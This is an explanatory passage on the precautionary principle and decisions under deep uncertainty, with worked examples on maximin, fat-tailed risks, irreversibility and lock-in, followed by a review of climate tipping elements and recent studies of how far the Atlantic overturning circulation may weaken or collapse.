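Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, deny that the cautious option is so cheap or so safe. They argue that nobody knows in enough detail what a working carbon-free global energy system would look like or how to build it in time. A strict policy might also drive polluting industries abroad or bring to power a government that abandons climate policy. Their objection is weaker for electricity, where solar power has become much cheaper, than for shipping, aviation and heavy haulage. Gardiner's second condition therefore has to be checked for each measure, not assumed for climate policy as a whole.

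Even people who agree to decide without probabilities may disagree about which option is cautious. Sven Ove Hansson, another philosopher, imagines a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it but would do some harm to animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the outcomes are:

| | Only iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
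|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Doing nothing is the better choice under maximin, because its worst result is −12, compared with −17 for adding iron. A rival rule, minimax regret, compares each result with the best one possible in the same circumstances. Adding iron can fall short of that best result by at most 5 and doing nothing by as much as 7, so adding iron is the better choice under this rule. Hansson considers maximin the truly precautionary rule, while other writers prefer minimax regret because it counts the benefits that people give up.

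### Steel's two tests

Steel argues that Gardiner's conditions cover only cases too easy to be useful. If a precaution means giving up almost nothing and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, nearly every decision rule recommends it. Gardiner's core case therefore gives little guidance when a precaution requires substantial sacrifices or creates dangers of its own.

Steel instead treats the principle as a template with three adjustable parts: how bad the harm has to be, how much evidence there has to be for it, and what precaution follows. His basic requirement, which resembles Rio's, is that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of a serious threat. Any version of the template must also satisfy proportionality, which he divides into two tests. Consistency means that the version used to justify a precaution must not also be a reason to reject it. Efficiency means that among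 precautions that pass the consistency test, less costly ones are preferable.

Suppose a pesticide might kill the insects that pollinate crops, but banning it might let locusts destroy the harvest. A rule against anything that could cause a famine would forbid both the pesticide and the ban, so it fails the consistency test. Steel would raise the standard of evidence only as far as needed to avoid this conflict. If field trials show serious harm to pollinators but the locust plague is speculative, a rule that requires some field evidence supports the ban without forbidding it. Efficiency then favours a narrower measure, such as a ban on spraying during flowering, if it would protect the insects equally well.

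Steel illustrates the tests with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The principle cannot justify a preemptive war if every version that recommends the war also recommends against it. The same test limits the principle's use against lock-in. A world government strong enough to prevent every dangerous use of technology might itself become a permanent tyranny. If the evidence for both dangers is about equally good, no consistent version of the principle would recommend creating such a government. Critics reject the principle because of such conflicts, but people can at least use Steel's tests to identify them before acting.

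### Weitzman's fat tails

Long-term catastrophes can look trivial in a conventional cost-benefit analysis because economists discount future losses. Gardiner repeats a calculation about losing all the real estate in Denmark, then worth about $238 billion. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, losing it in 500 years counts as a loss of only $6 today.

Weitzman argued in 2009 that the chance of extreme outcomes could matter more than the discount rate. A probability distribution has a fat tail if the chance of an outcome shrinks slowly as the outcome gets more extreme. The table compares two cases in which a loss of 10 has a 10 per cent chance. Each time the loss grows tenfold, its chance falls a hundredfold in the first case but only fivefold in the second.

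| Loss | Chance, falling quickly | Contribution to expected loss | Chance, falling slowly | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 2% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.01 | 0.4% | 4 |
| 10,000 | 0.00001% | 0.001 | 0.08% | 8 |
| Total | | 1.111 | | 15 |

An analyst can ignore the bottom rows if chances fall quickly as losses grow, but if they fall slowly, the bottom row contributes more than half of the total. Adding a row for a loss of 100,000 with a chance of 0.016 per cent would raise the total from 15 to 31. The result would then depend mainly on events so rare that nobody has data on them.

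Weitzman thought that climate damage had a fat tail because people do not know the spread of possible outcomes. If outcomes follow a bell curve with a known spread, the chance of an outcome more than five standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If the average is known but the spread has to be estimated from three observations, the chance of exceeding the average by more than five estimated standard deviations is about 1 in 130. More data would reduce this chance, but extreme warming lies outside the historical record.

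He combined this with a standard assumption about welfare, that an extra unit of consumption is worth more the poorer people are, with no upper limit as consumption approaches zero. Together, these imply that the amount society should give up now to secure one more unit of future consumption is infinite. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. He then put a limit on the value of civilisation's survival, rather than concluding that humanity should spend everything on the climate, and found that the amount society should give up depended heavily on that limit.

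William Nordhaus, whose economic model of climate change had favoured modest early cuts in emissions, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. It requires that society be willing to pay any amount to reduce a tiny chance of ruin. In practice people accept small risks of death for modest benefits, and the same reasoning would justify unlimited spending on asteroids and every other conceivable disaster. He also pointed out that if governments learn that warming is worse than expected, they can cut emissions faster and avoid the most extreme outcomes.

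Nordhaus's first objection refutes the infinite result, since any limit on the possible loss makes the expected loss finite. But the finite estimate can still depend mostly on where an analyst sets the limit, as in the table, so an analyst who omits the worst outcomes is making a large assumption without evidence. His point about learning depends on society's ability to change course, so it applies well to slow damage that later policy can reduce, but poorly to a collapse that nobody notices until it is irreversible.

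### Which reasons apply to lock-in

Small changes to the technology example show that the three reasons for caution are separate. In the original version, with known odds and a moderate loss, the only reason to delay was the prospect of learning more. Suppose instead that no test will ever help, and that credible estimates of the chance that the technology is safe run from 60 to 95 per cent. The expected value of deploying then ranges from −22 to 23.5, and the reason for caution is that nobody knows the probability. Now suppose everyone agrees that the technology is 99.9 per cent safe, but a failure would cause a loss of 100,000. The size of that loss gives deploying an expected value of about −70, even though the odds are known and there is nothing to learn.

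People can also give bad outcomes extra weight when they know the probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) calls this attitude risk-avoidance and argues that risk-avoidance is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than an aversion to unknown probabilities. For example, someone who treats the 20 per cent chance of harm in the original example as if it were 30 per cent would value deployment at −9 instead of 4. Weitzman's argument does not depend on this attitude, because fat tails can dominate even an ordinary expected value.

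Of the reasons for precaution, learning bears most directly on lock-in, because lock-in makes it harder for people to act on what they discover later. This applies even to an arrangement that looks good. A convention that is 80 per cent sure of its constitution might still do better to adopt it for a limited term, as MacAskill suggests. The argument is weaker if a society is unlikely to discover anything new, or if its rulers would ignore what it discovered.

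Most claims about long-term lock-in, including MacAskill's estimates, also lack probabilities. But Gardiner's other conditions must hold too, and whether people have little to lose depends on the precaution. They lose little if a treaty's parties must renew it every 20 years, but halting AI development for that long could delay cures for many diseases.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) applies the precautionary principle to human extinction by AI. Druzin and his co-authors argue that states have a duty under international law to reduce this risk even though scientists disagree about its probability. They base the duty partly on the human right to life, which covers extinction much more clearly than it covers a permanent tyranny that everyone survives.

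Some cases of lock-in, such as the width of railway track, do not risk extreme losses, but a world tyranny does. The length of a tyranny may itself have a fat tail. In the earlier comparison of regimes, one with a constant 10 per cent risk of falling each term completes nine terms on average. If the risk is instead 10 per cent divided by the term number, every regime still falls eventually, but some last so long that the average number of terms is infinite. The finite lifetime of civilisation limits this average, just as a limit on the possible loss makes Weitzman's expected loss finite. The expected harm then depends on how long civilisation could last, which nobody knows.

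## The case against a special rule of precaution

Critics of the precautionary principle argue that a rule in favour of caution gives no guidance when every option is dangerous. They also think that a careful cost-benefit analysis already gives irreversible harm the weight it deserves. Few of them object to precaution itself, and most accept that a government may act before it has proof.

### Risks on every side

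In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) criticized strong versions of the principle, which demand regulation even when nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm. He argued that such a principle "leads in no direction at all" because regulating and not regulating both create risks, so a rule against risky steps forbids both.

Precaution against one risk can increase others. A government that fears a meltdown might close its nuclear reactors, but the country would then burn more coal and gas, which pollute the air and warm the planet. Closing reactors can also cause deaths by raising electricity prices. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan shut down its reactors and power became more expensive. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that people heated their homes less as a result,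 and that more people died from the cold than from the accident itself.

Sunstein attributes the precautionary principle's appeal to how people perceive risk. They mind losing what they have more than missing an equal gain, and many assume that nature is benign and new technology is not. They also worry more about hazards that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, than about less vivid ones, such as heat waves. Because people overlook some of the risks, the principle seems to recommend a definite course.

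Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong principle as a rule about who has to prove safety. The rule works well when a company wants to sell a new chemical and everyone else can manage without it. It helps less with a choice between coal and nuclear power, since a regulator could demand proof of safety from the supporters of either.

Steel's consistency test gives a better answer. There is strong evidence that coal smoke kills people every year, so a version of the principle that requires solid evidence could favour keeping well-run reactors open. Sunstein's argument is therefore decisive against rules triggered by the mere possibility of harm, but much weaker against rules that set a standard of evidence.

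### Sunstein's narrower principles

Three years later, Sunstein proposed two precautionary principles of his own in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay something to keep the option of preventing it later. Under the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, they should take special precautions against the worst case. His later book *Averting Catastrophe* adds that maximin may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is disastrous enough.

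Sunstein also had to say which harms count as irreversible, because in one sense they all do, since time runs in one direction. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) points out that someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back, and that losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but calls for no special principle. He keeps two narrower meanings: the loss of flexibility, which he thinks fits climate change best, and the loss of something unique, such as a species, which people do not value as they value money. Only the first can be used to estimate how much to spend on prevention.

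Sunstein concedes little to defenders of precaution with his principle for irreversible harm, which restates an argument from quasi-option value that a good cost-benefit analysis would include anyway. He concedes more with his principle for catastrophes, because it sometimes bases the decision on the worst case, and he had earlier criticised people for focusing on bad outcomes and ignoring their probability. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* he accepts, against a standard view in economics, that people sometimes cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes they can imagine.

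Sunstein still wants officials to ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and what they would give up to avoid it. Gardiner's conditions for using maximin involve much the same questions. The two differ mainly over how often those conditions hold, and Sunstein thinks they rarely do.

### Irreversible losses on both sides

Sunstein's narrower principles face his original objection whenever both courses of action have irreversible effects. Sunstein discusses the American judge Richard Posner's argument that modest emission cuts now are like buying an option, because they make it cheaper to stop warming later. But money spent on cutting emissions is also hard to recover, and even Fisher accepted that quasi-option value alone does not determine whether to invest more or less now.

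The answer depends on how large each loss is and how long it lasts. Suppose a government can build low-carbon plant today or wait ten years to learn how harmful warming is. If warming proves mild, building now will have wasted 4 a year over the plant's 30-year working life. If warming proves severe, the government would have needed the plant anyway, and the ten more years of emissions caused by waiting will do extra damage of 2 a year for 300 years. The table gives the total for each loss at three discount rates, and the chance of severe warming above which building now is better.

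| Discount rate | Waste if warming is mild | Damage if warming is severe | Build now if the chance of severe warming exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 | 600 | 17% |
| 1% | 103 | 190 | 35% |
| 3% | 78 | 67 | 54% |

Without discounting, the long life of carbon dioxide matters more than the sunk plant. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the sunk plant matters more, because damage in the later centuries adds almost nothing to the total. If the damage lasted only 30 years, it would total 60 even without discounting, and building now would make sense only if severe warming were at least twice as likely as mild warming. The economist Charles Kolstad similarly found in *Fundamental Irreversibilities in Stock Externalities* (1996) that the balance depends on how fast the pollution and the capital each decay, as well as on how much damage people expect.

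A society loses little flexibility by waiting if, on learning bad news, it can still put everything right by cutting its emissions to zero. The build-up of carbon dioxide restricts later choices most when people would want to go further and remove carbon from the air. Overshoot pathways assume that they will want to do this, which strengthens the case for early cuts. Cheaper solar power also strengthens it, because it reduces what a government wastes if warming proves mild. Sunstein himself concludes that the irreversible losses from climate change justify the irreversible costs of larger cuts.

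### Counting the same harm twice

A stricter objection is that any rule giving extra weight to irreversibility counts it twice. In the earlier example of a technology that nobody can withdraw, deploying a safe technology gains 30 if the government acts now and 20 if it waits for conclusive tests, while deploying an unsafe one loses 100. The calculation already includes irreversibility, because the whole loss of 100 comes from being unable to withdraw the technology.

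Now suppose the chance that it is safe is 95 per cent. Deploying now is worth 0.95 × 30 − 0.05 × 100 = 23.5, and waiting is worth 0.95 × 20 = 19, so the government should deploy. If officials double the loss to 200 because it is irreversible, deploying seems to be worth only 18.5, so they wait. But the original loss of 100 already counted the harm in full, so waiting gives up 4.5 in expected value.

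This is a sound objection to adding a penalty to a complete calculation. Defenders of precaution reply that the calculation is rarely complete, because it needs probabilities that nobody has. Some economists, including Milton Friedman, denied that this is a problem, arguing that people's choices always reveal the probabilities they implicitly assign. But someone forced to bet on Norway's form of government in the year 3000 would also reveal a probability, and that probability should not be the basis for a policy.

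Critics can answer that precautionary rules need probabilities as well. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) makes this point about AI systems that might be able to suffer. One proposal is to protect any system whose chance of sentience passes some threshold, but the margins of error are so wide that nobody can say with confidence whether a system passes it. A ban on building any system whose consciousness is uncertain has the same problem, because experts disagree even about whether today's language models are an uncertain case.

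There is also a logical difficulty. Imagine two energy plans with the same three possible outcomes:

| | Excellent | Fair | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 9% | 90% | 1% |
| Plan B | 97% | 1% | 2% |

One precise version of the precautionary principle compares two options and rejects the one that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe, as long as neither chance is negligible. If twice as likely counts as sufficient, the rule rejects an option with double the chance of catastrophe, however much better its other outcomes are. The philosopher Martin Peterson proved in 2006 that such rules conflict with ordinary assumptions about rational choice. His critics replied that he had assumed people can rank every outcome, which they often cannot do in the cases the principle is meant for.

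Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that the conflict remains without that assumption. It arises if there is even one choice of this kind in which the riskier option is acceptable. A defender could insist that no benefit, however large, justifies a noticeably higher chance of catastrophe, but hardly anyone would accept this.

Stewart also explores applying expected value first and precaution second. Decision-makers calculate each option's expected value under every credible set of probabilities and keep the options that come out best under at least one set. They then use a cautious rule to choose among those.

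In the earlier case where no test will help and estimates of the chance that the technology is safe range from 60 to 95 per cent, each option is best on some estimates. Neither is therefore ruled out, and maximin then rejects deployment. If the estimates ranged only from 80 to 95 per cent, deployment would be better on all of them, and maximin would not be used. This avoids double counting, because precaution applies only where the calculation gives no single answer. It also reduces precaution to a tie-breaker, a much smaller role than it has in the Wingspread statement.

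### Tiny chances of vast losses

Expected-value reasoning also has a serious weakness, because very small probabilities of very large losses can dominate the calculation. Anyone who can describe a large enough disaster could then claim the whole public budget. Suppose a project has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a future civilisation of 10²⁰ people. In expectation it saves 100 million lives, so it would take priority over a vaccine that is certain to save a million.

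Such cases, which critics of precaution sometimes use against rules that focus on the worst outcome, are just as much a problem for the critics' own method. One remedy is to cap the value of what people could lose, as Weitzman did, but the answer then depends on the cap. Another is to ignore any risk below some threshold, such as one in a million a year, but a government that did so could miss a substantial danger made up of many small risks. A thousand separate hazards, each with a chance of one in two million a year, together give a chance of about one in 2,000 a year, or 5 per cent over a century.

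A better reason for ignoring far-fetched stories is that they can support either side. If someone imagines a remote chain of events in which banning a technology saves civilisation, someone else can usually imagine one in which the ban destroys it. Without evidence that one chain is more likely than the other, neither should affect the decision. Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic excludes the same stories, so the critics and the more careful defenders of precaution agree on this point.

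### The cost of delay

Waiting can look harmless because its victims are hard to identify. Suppose a new vaccine would save 10,000 lives a year but has a 1 per cent chance of a hidden side effect that would kill 50,000 people before anyone noticed. A further two-year trial would prevent 500 deaths on average, but delaying the vaccine would lead to almost 20,000. The regulator would face an inquiry over the side effect, but the families of those who died waiting might never know that the vaccine could have saved them. Delay can also cause permanent losses. If income grows by 2 per cent a year, a one-year interruption that people never make up leaves everyone about 2 per cent poorer at every later date.

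In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to an extreme case, the settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He estimated that if each of its stars could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling it would lose about 100 trillion potential human lives.

Bostrom concluded from this that safety matters far more than speed, even though the argument seems to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades loses only a tiny fraction of what they offer, while extinction loses all of it. If the opportunity lasts a billion years, then by the critics' own method, cutting the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years.

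The conclusion depends on counting people who do not yet exist. Suppose a ten-year pause in AI development would lead to 100 million deaths that new medicines could have prevented, and an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive. Someone who counts only the living should support the pause if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1.25 percentage points. By Bostrom's calculation, a reduction of one in 100 million would be enough. Much of the disagreement about slowing AI may therefore come from different views about future people rather than different estimates of the risk.

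Bostrom's argument applies only to temporary delays that make the world safer. A ban that prevented space settlement forever would cause nearly as great a loss as extinction, so advocates of a pause also have to consider whether it could become permanent.

### Precautions that lock in

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. In the most studied version, aircraft would spray sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere, where it forms reflective particles. The particles fall out within a year or two, but the carbon dioxide whose warming they offset stays in the air for centuries, so the aircraft would have to keep flying.

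Suppose greenhouse gases add 0.2°C of warming per decade and the particles cancel all of it. If the flights stop after ten years, 0.2°C of hidden warming returns, but after fifty years it would be 1°C, most of it within a decade or so, which is several times the normal pace. Researchers call this rapid warming termination shock. It could be especially dangerous for systems that tip because of the rate of change, since they might survive the same warming if it came slowly. Stopping the flights therefore gets harder the longer they continue, as leaving does in Arthur's market.

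Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (2018) that a sudden and lasting stop to solar geoengineering is less likely than it seems. Countries could keep spare equipment, and many would have the means and a strong motive to restart the programme before much of the warming returned. Governments could also phase it out over decades, or remove carbon dioxide so that there was less warming to offset. Geoengineering would thus be very hard to reverse over ten years but not necessarily over a hundred. A rule against irreversible harm does not clearly settle whether to use it, because refusing to use it might allow another irreversible harm, such as the collapse of an ice sheet.

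Emergency powers often outlast their emergencies for political reasons. Egypt declared a state of emergency after the assassination of President Anwar Sadat in 1981 and kept it in force until 2012. France declared one after the Paris attacks of 2015 and ended it within two years, but only after writing several of its powers into ordinary law. Ministers who give up such powers risk being blamed for the next attack, but they seldom face consequences for keeping them unnecessarily.

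Egypt's emergency ended after an uprising, and surveillance meant to prevent catastrophe could make uprisings much harder. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom suggests that preventing small groups from using new technologies to destroy civilisation might require close surveillance of almost everyone and effective global governance. He acknowledges that the same tools could help a despot. In MacAskill's account for Forethought, an AGI that enforces a constitution would watch for attempts to build military AI systems disloyal to it. The same monitoring would stop both terrorists and democratic rebels. MacAskill thinks even a treaty between two countries could bind them indefinitely if each could verify that the other's military and police AI obeyed it.

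An expected-value calculation can at least make the choice clear. Suppose a world government would cut the chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, but might become a permanent tyranny in which the future is worth only a fifth as much. If a future with neither is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0, the expected value is 0.95 without the government and 0.99 × (1 − 0.8q) with it, where q is the chance of tyranny. The government therefore does more harm than good if q exceeds about 5 per cent. Nobody knows q that precisely, but the calculation shows why narrower precautions should be considered first. For example, an international inspectorate for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens might prevent some of the same catastrophes without having enough power to become a tyranny.

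## Can climate tipping points be located and undone?

In climate policy, people often don't know which step is the dangerous one, although those who argue about precaution usually assume they do. Scientists have identified a dozen or more parts of the climate system that may have tipping points, but they can place most thresholds only to within two degrees or more. They know even less about which changes people could reverse.

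### The current list

*The implications of overshooting 1.5 °C on Earth system tipping elements* (Ritchie, Steinert and colleagues, 2026) reviews twelve of these parts, which climate scientists call tipping elements. The review grew out of the *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, by Lenton, Milkoreit and colleagues, to which 160 authors contributed. The table gives best estimates, with ranges in brackets. Thresholds are in °C above the pre-industrial temperature.

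| Tipping element | Threshold (°C) | Years to tip | Could it recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.2 (1.0–1.5) | 10 | Partly, with difficulty |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 (0.8–3.0) | 10,000 (1,000–15,000) | Partial regrowth after some overshoots |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 (1.0–3.0) | 2,000 (500–13,000) | Few studies; the sea-level rise could last for millennia |
| Land permafrost | 1.5 (1.0–2.3) | 200 (100–300) | Some ground refreezes, but most of the lost carbon stays lost |
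| North Atlantic subpolar gyre | 1.8 (1.1–3.8) | 10 (5–50) | Unknown |
| Mountain glaciers | 2.0 (1.5–3.0) | 200 (50–1,000) | Some steep glaciers partly regrow |
| West African monsoon | 2.8 (2.0–3.5) | 50 (10–500) | Unknown |
| Marine basins of East Antarctica | 3.0 (2.0–6.0) | 2,000 (500–10,000) | Only after cooling far below pre-industrial levels |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 (2.0–6.0) | 100 (50–200) | Unclear; rainfall may change lastingly |
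| AMOC | 4.0 (1.4–8.0) | 50 (15–300) | Disputed |
| Boreal forest | 4.0 (1.4–5.0) | 100 (50–100) | Generally, over centuries |
| Rest of East Antarctica | 7.5 (6.0–10.0) | 10,000 | Not reviewed |

The subpolar gyre is the part of the Atlantic circulation south of Iceland, where surface water cools and sinks.

The world has warmed by about 1.4°C, which is already past the best estimate of the tipping threshold for corals and within the estimated ranges for the two most vulnerable ice sheets. Ritchie and colleagues think it about as likely as not that three elements would tip if warming settled at 1.5°C, and five at 2°C. At 3°C, they consider it likely (a chance of more than 66 per cent) that eight would tip.

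Other pressures can lower these thresholds. The table's 3.5°C for the Amazon is an estimate for warming alone, but Lenton and colleagues warn that warming and deforestation together could cause widespread dieback below 2°C. Countries that share the forest can therefore make it safer by felling less of it, even if they have little influence on global temperature. Local action can also help reefs, because pollution and overfishing make them more vulnerable to heat.

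### Corals and ice sheets

Heat can kill corals within weeks or months. A reef counts as collapsed when it has too little living coral to support its usual range of species and fails to recover for a decade or more. The threshold is typically living coral on less than a tenth of the surface. The usual estimates are that 70 to 90 per cent of reefs would disappear at 1.5°C of warming and 99 per cent at 2°C. A reef takes a decade to collapse, so a slow response has almost no chance of saving corals during an overshoot that lasts a century.

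The best estimate for how long Greenland's ice would take to disappear is 10,000 years, a hundred times as long as that century. If the temperature falls again soon enough, most of the ice will still be there, and the sheet may stabilise or partly regrow. But it may keep melting if its surface has sunk too far, because the air is warmer at lower altitudes.

Under the inverse-square law for the fold model, the length of an overshoot matters more than its height. If an ice sheet can survive at most 100 years above its threshold when the peak is 0.1°C too high, it can survive 200 years only if the peak is no more than 0.025°C too high. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that shortening an overshoot may be even more important than lowering its peak. (An example in their review applies the law backwards, cutting the safe time from 100 years to 25 when the height doubles. The correct figure is about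 71 years.) In practice, a higher overshoot also lasts longer because it takes more time to come down from the peak.

They used this theory to estimate how much a return to 1.5°C within 100 years would reduce the risk of tipping. With a peak of 2°C, the number of elements that are as likely as not to tip falls from five to three. With a peak of 3°C, the number likely to tip falls from eight to four. However, they don't think anyone could remove carbon dioxide fast enough to bring the temperature down from 3°C in that time.

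Even a much smaller overshoot would be hard to reverse. A return to 1.5°C by 2100 looks feasible only if warming peaks at about 1.8°C or less, and current policies lead to about 2.6°C. In scenarios that achieve this return, people remove 7 to 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year. They now remove about 2 billion, mostly through forestry and other uses of land. The oceans and land would also offset some of the removal. They now absorb more than half of the carbon dioxide people emit, but they would absorb less, or even release some, as the amount in the air fell.

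Temporarily overshooting a tipping threshold can do lasting damage even if the system recovers. Greenland would lose ice throughout the overshoot, raising sea level. Even if the ice sheet survived, its meltwater might tip the AMOC, which responds much faster. The thresholds for Greenland and West Antarctica may also lie below 1.5°C, so returning to 1.5°C might not prevent the loss of either ice sheet. Losing both could raise sea level by about 10 metres. Ritchie and colleagues therefore recommend bringing warming back to about 1°C in the long run.

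### How much will the AMOC weaken?

The AMOC has the widest threshold range in the table, from 1.4 to 8°C. It carries warm, salty water north, where the water loses heat to the air, becomes dense enough to sink, and returns south at depth. The flow partly sustains itself. If it slows, less salt reaches the north, the water there becomes lighter, less of it sinks, and the flow slows further. Oceanographers call this the salt-advection feedback.

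Climate models consistently project that the AMOC will weaken this century, but by widely varying amounts. In an intermediate-emissions scenario, the projected weakening by 2100 ranges from 3 to 72 per cent across models, according to *Future changes in the AMOC* (Portmann, Swingedouw and Chavent, 2025).

In a paper published in *Science Advances* in April 2026, Portmann and three co-authors tried to narrow this range. They looked for features of today's ocean that predict how much the AMOC later weakens in each model, then used the observed values of those features to estimate the real weakening. To compare statistical methods, they left out one model at a time and checked how well the rest predicted its result. Ridge-regularised regression, which limits how strongly the estimate can depend on any one feature, performed best. According to climatetippingpoints.info's *News Explainer* (2026),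 climate scientists had not used it for this purpose before.

To Vima reported that the team estimated the AMOC would weaken by 51 ± 8 per cent by the 2090s, compared with 32 ± 37 per cent for the plain average of the models. Much of the difference comes from correcting the models' errors in South Atlantic surface salinity, according to ICCI's *AMOC May Weaken by Around 50% This Century with Even “Moderate” Emissions* (2026).

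The margin of 8 points is probably too narrow, because leaving out one model at a time tests whether the method can predict that model from the others but cannot reveal a mistake they all share. Caltech's *Atlantic Ocean Current Expected to Undergo Limited Weakening with Climate Change* describes a study from a year earlier, in which David Bonan and colleagues also used observations to constrain the models but reached a much milder conclusion. The answer therefore depends heavily on which observations a team uses and how.

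Direct measurements suggest that the circulation is weakening. Xing and colleagues, also writing in *Science Advances* in April 2026, compared measurements from four lines of moored instruments in the North Atlantic. The deep part of the circulation on the western side declined consistently at all four over about two decades, as ICCI's *Increasing Evidence of AMOC Weakening Across the North Atlantic* (2026) reports. The circulation strengthened on the eastern side, which offsets some of the decline in the total. Two decades is a short record for a current that also varies naturally, and a decline of this kind isn't a measure of how close the current is to a threshold.

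### Could it collapse?

Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, concluded that the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) is unlikely to collapse this century. They studied 34 climate models under two extreme conditions, a quadrupling of carbon dioxide and a huge inflow of fresh water to the North Atlantic. According to The Independent, the AMOC weakened by 20 to 81 per cent over 90 years but did not stop in any model.

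In their explanation, winds around Antarctica draw deep water to the surface, and an equal amount has to sink somewhere else. If enough water began to sink in the Pacific, sinking in the Atlantic could stop altogether. Pacific sinking developed in nearly all the models, but it was too weak to balance the water rising around Antarctica, so some water kept sinking in the Atlantic. Baker told Scientific American that a complete stop was unlikely but not impossible.

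*Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra, 2026) tested whether the speed of warming could decide the outcome for the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC). The researchers ran one detailed climate model three times, each time steadily raising carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level to about four times that level.

| Yearly rise in CO₂ | Length of run | What the AMOC did |
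|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ppm | 1,750 years | Stayed strong, even at 5.5°C of warming |
| 2.5 ppm | 350 years | Began to collapse at 2.02°C |
| 5.0 ppm | 175 years | Began to collapse at 1.99°C |

The actual rise averaged 2.6 ppm a year between 2015 and 2025.

In the slow run, heat had time to spread downwards, so surface and deeper water became lighter together and the surface water could still sink. More evaporation made the Atlantic saltier, and retreating sea ice exposed more water to the cold air. In the faster runs, the surface became lighter much sooner than the deep ocean, and the sinking stopped.

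The team reproduced the effect in a far simpler model that divides the Atlantic into five boxes. Fresh water entering the north makes the current less stable. This inflow started at 0.45 sverdrups (one sverdrup is a million cubic metres per second) and fell by 0.04 for every degree that the northern ocean warmed, to imitate the growing evaporation. When the northern air has warmed by 5°C, the current can survive only if the inflow is below 0.342 sverdrups.

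When the air warmed by 0.01°C a year, the ocean kept up well enough for the current to survive. The ocean eventually warmed by 3.17°C, which reduced the inflow to 0.45 − 0.04 × 3.17 = 0.32. When the air warmed five times as fast to the same final temperature, the inflow fell too slowly and the current collapsed. This is tipping by rate, as in the earlier example of the ball and the moving valley, except that here the system's own response moves the valley.

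Thomas Stocker and Andreas Schmittner had already found the same behaviour in a simple ocean model in 1997, and *Rate-dependent Tipping of the AMOC under CO2 increase* (Terpstra, Falkena and colleagues, 2026) studies it in a model of intermediate complexity. The Utrecht team added a demonstration in a detailed model.

Warming thresholds can still be useful despite these results. The two faster runs collapsed at almost the same temperature, though one warmed twice as fast as the other, so a threshold of 2°C would have predicted both collapses. The run that avoided collapse took 1,750 years, which is not an option governments are choosing between today. In two standard emissions scenarios, the collapse began at 2.19°C and 2.78°C, a wider spread but still far below 5.5°C. van Westen and colleagues accept that warming levels may remain a useful guide over years to decades. They estimate from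 other models that a collapse could begin at about 2.5°C, around 2060. Reaching that level by then from today's 1.5°C would require warming of 0.29°C a decade, which is within the projected range of 0.27 to 0.36°C.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement between Baker's team and the Utrecht team is about how stable the AMOC is to begin with. The Utrecht model makes the current too stable, so the team added a constant 0.45 sverdrups of fresh water to correct it. That is close to the 0.5 sverdrups at which the model's AMOC collapses without any warming, and about 60 times today's melt from Greenland. With only 0.18 sverdrups, the AMOC recovered in the intermediate scenario in which it had collapsed with 0.45. There are good reasons to think the real current is closer to a threshold than the model's, but nobody knows how much closer, and whether the simulated AMOC collapses or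 recovers depends on that distance.

The studies also differed in length. Baker's runs covered 90 years, while the Utrecht team followed its emissions scenarios to 2500. In the Utrecht runs where the flow collapsed, water nearly stopped becoming dense enough to sink about a century before the flow fell below 5 sverdrups. A collapse that began in 2060 could therefore still look like ordinary weakening in 2100.

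The two teams also define "collapse" differently. The Utrecht simulations began with a flow of about 13 sverdrups. The largest weakening that Baker's team found, 81 per cent, would reduce that to about 2.5. The Utrecht team would regard this as a very weak circulation, but Baker's team does not consider a current collapsed if it still flows.

Taken together, the studies give good reason to doubt that the AMOC will stop completely by 2100, but much less reason to doubt that it could pass a point this century after which it weakens to a small fraction of its present strength.

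### Could a collapsed AMOC come back?

According to Carbon Brief, the oceanographer Henry Stommel proposed in 1961 that this kind of circulation can have two stable states, one strong and one weak. A circulation with two stable states would show hysteresis, which researchers have since found in much more detailed models when they add fresh water to the Atlantic.

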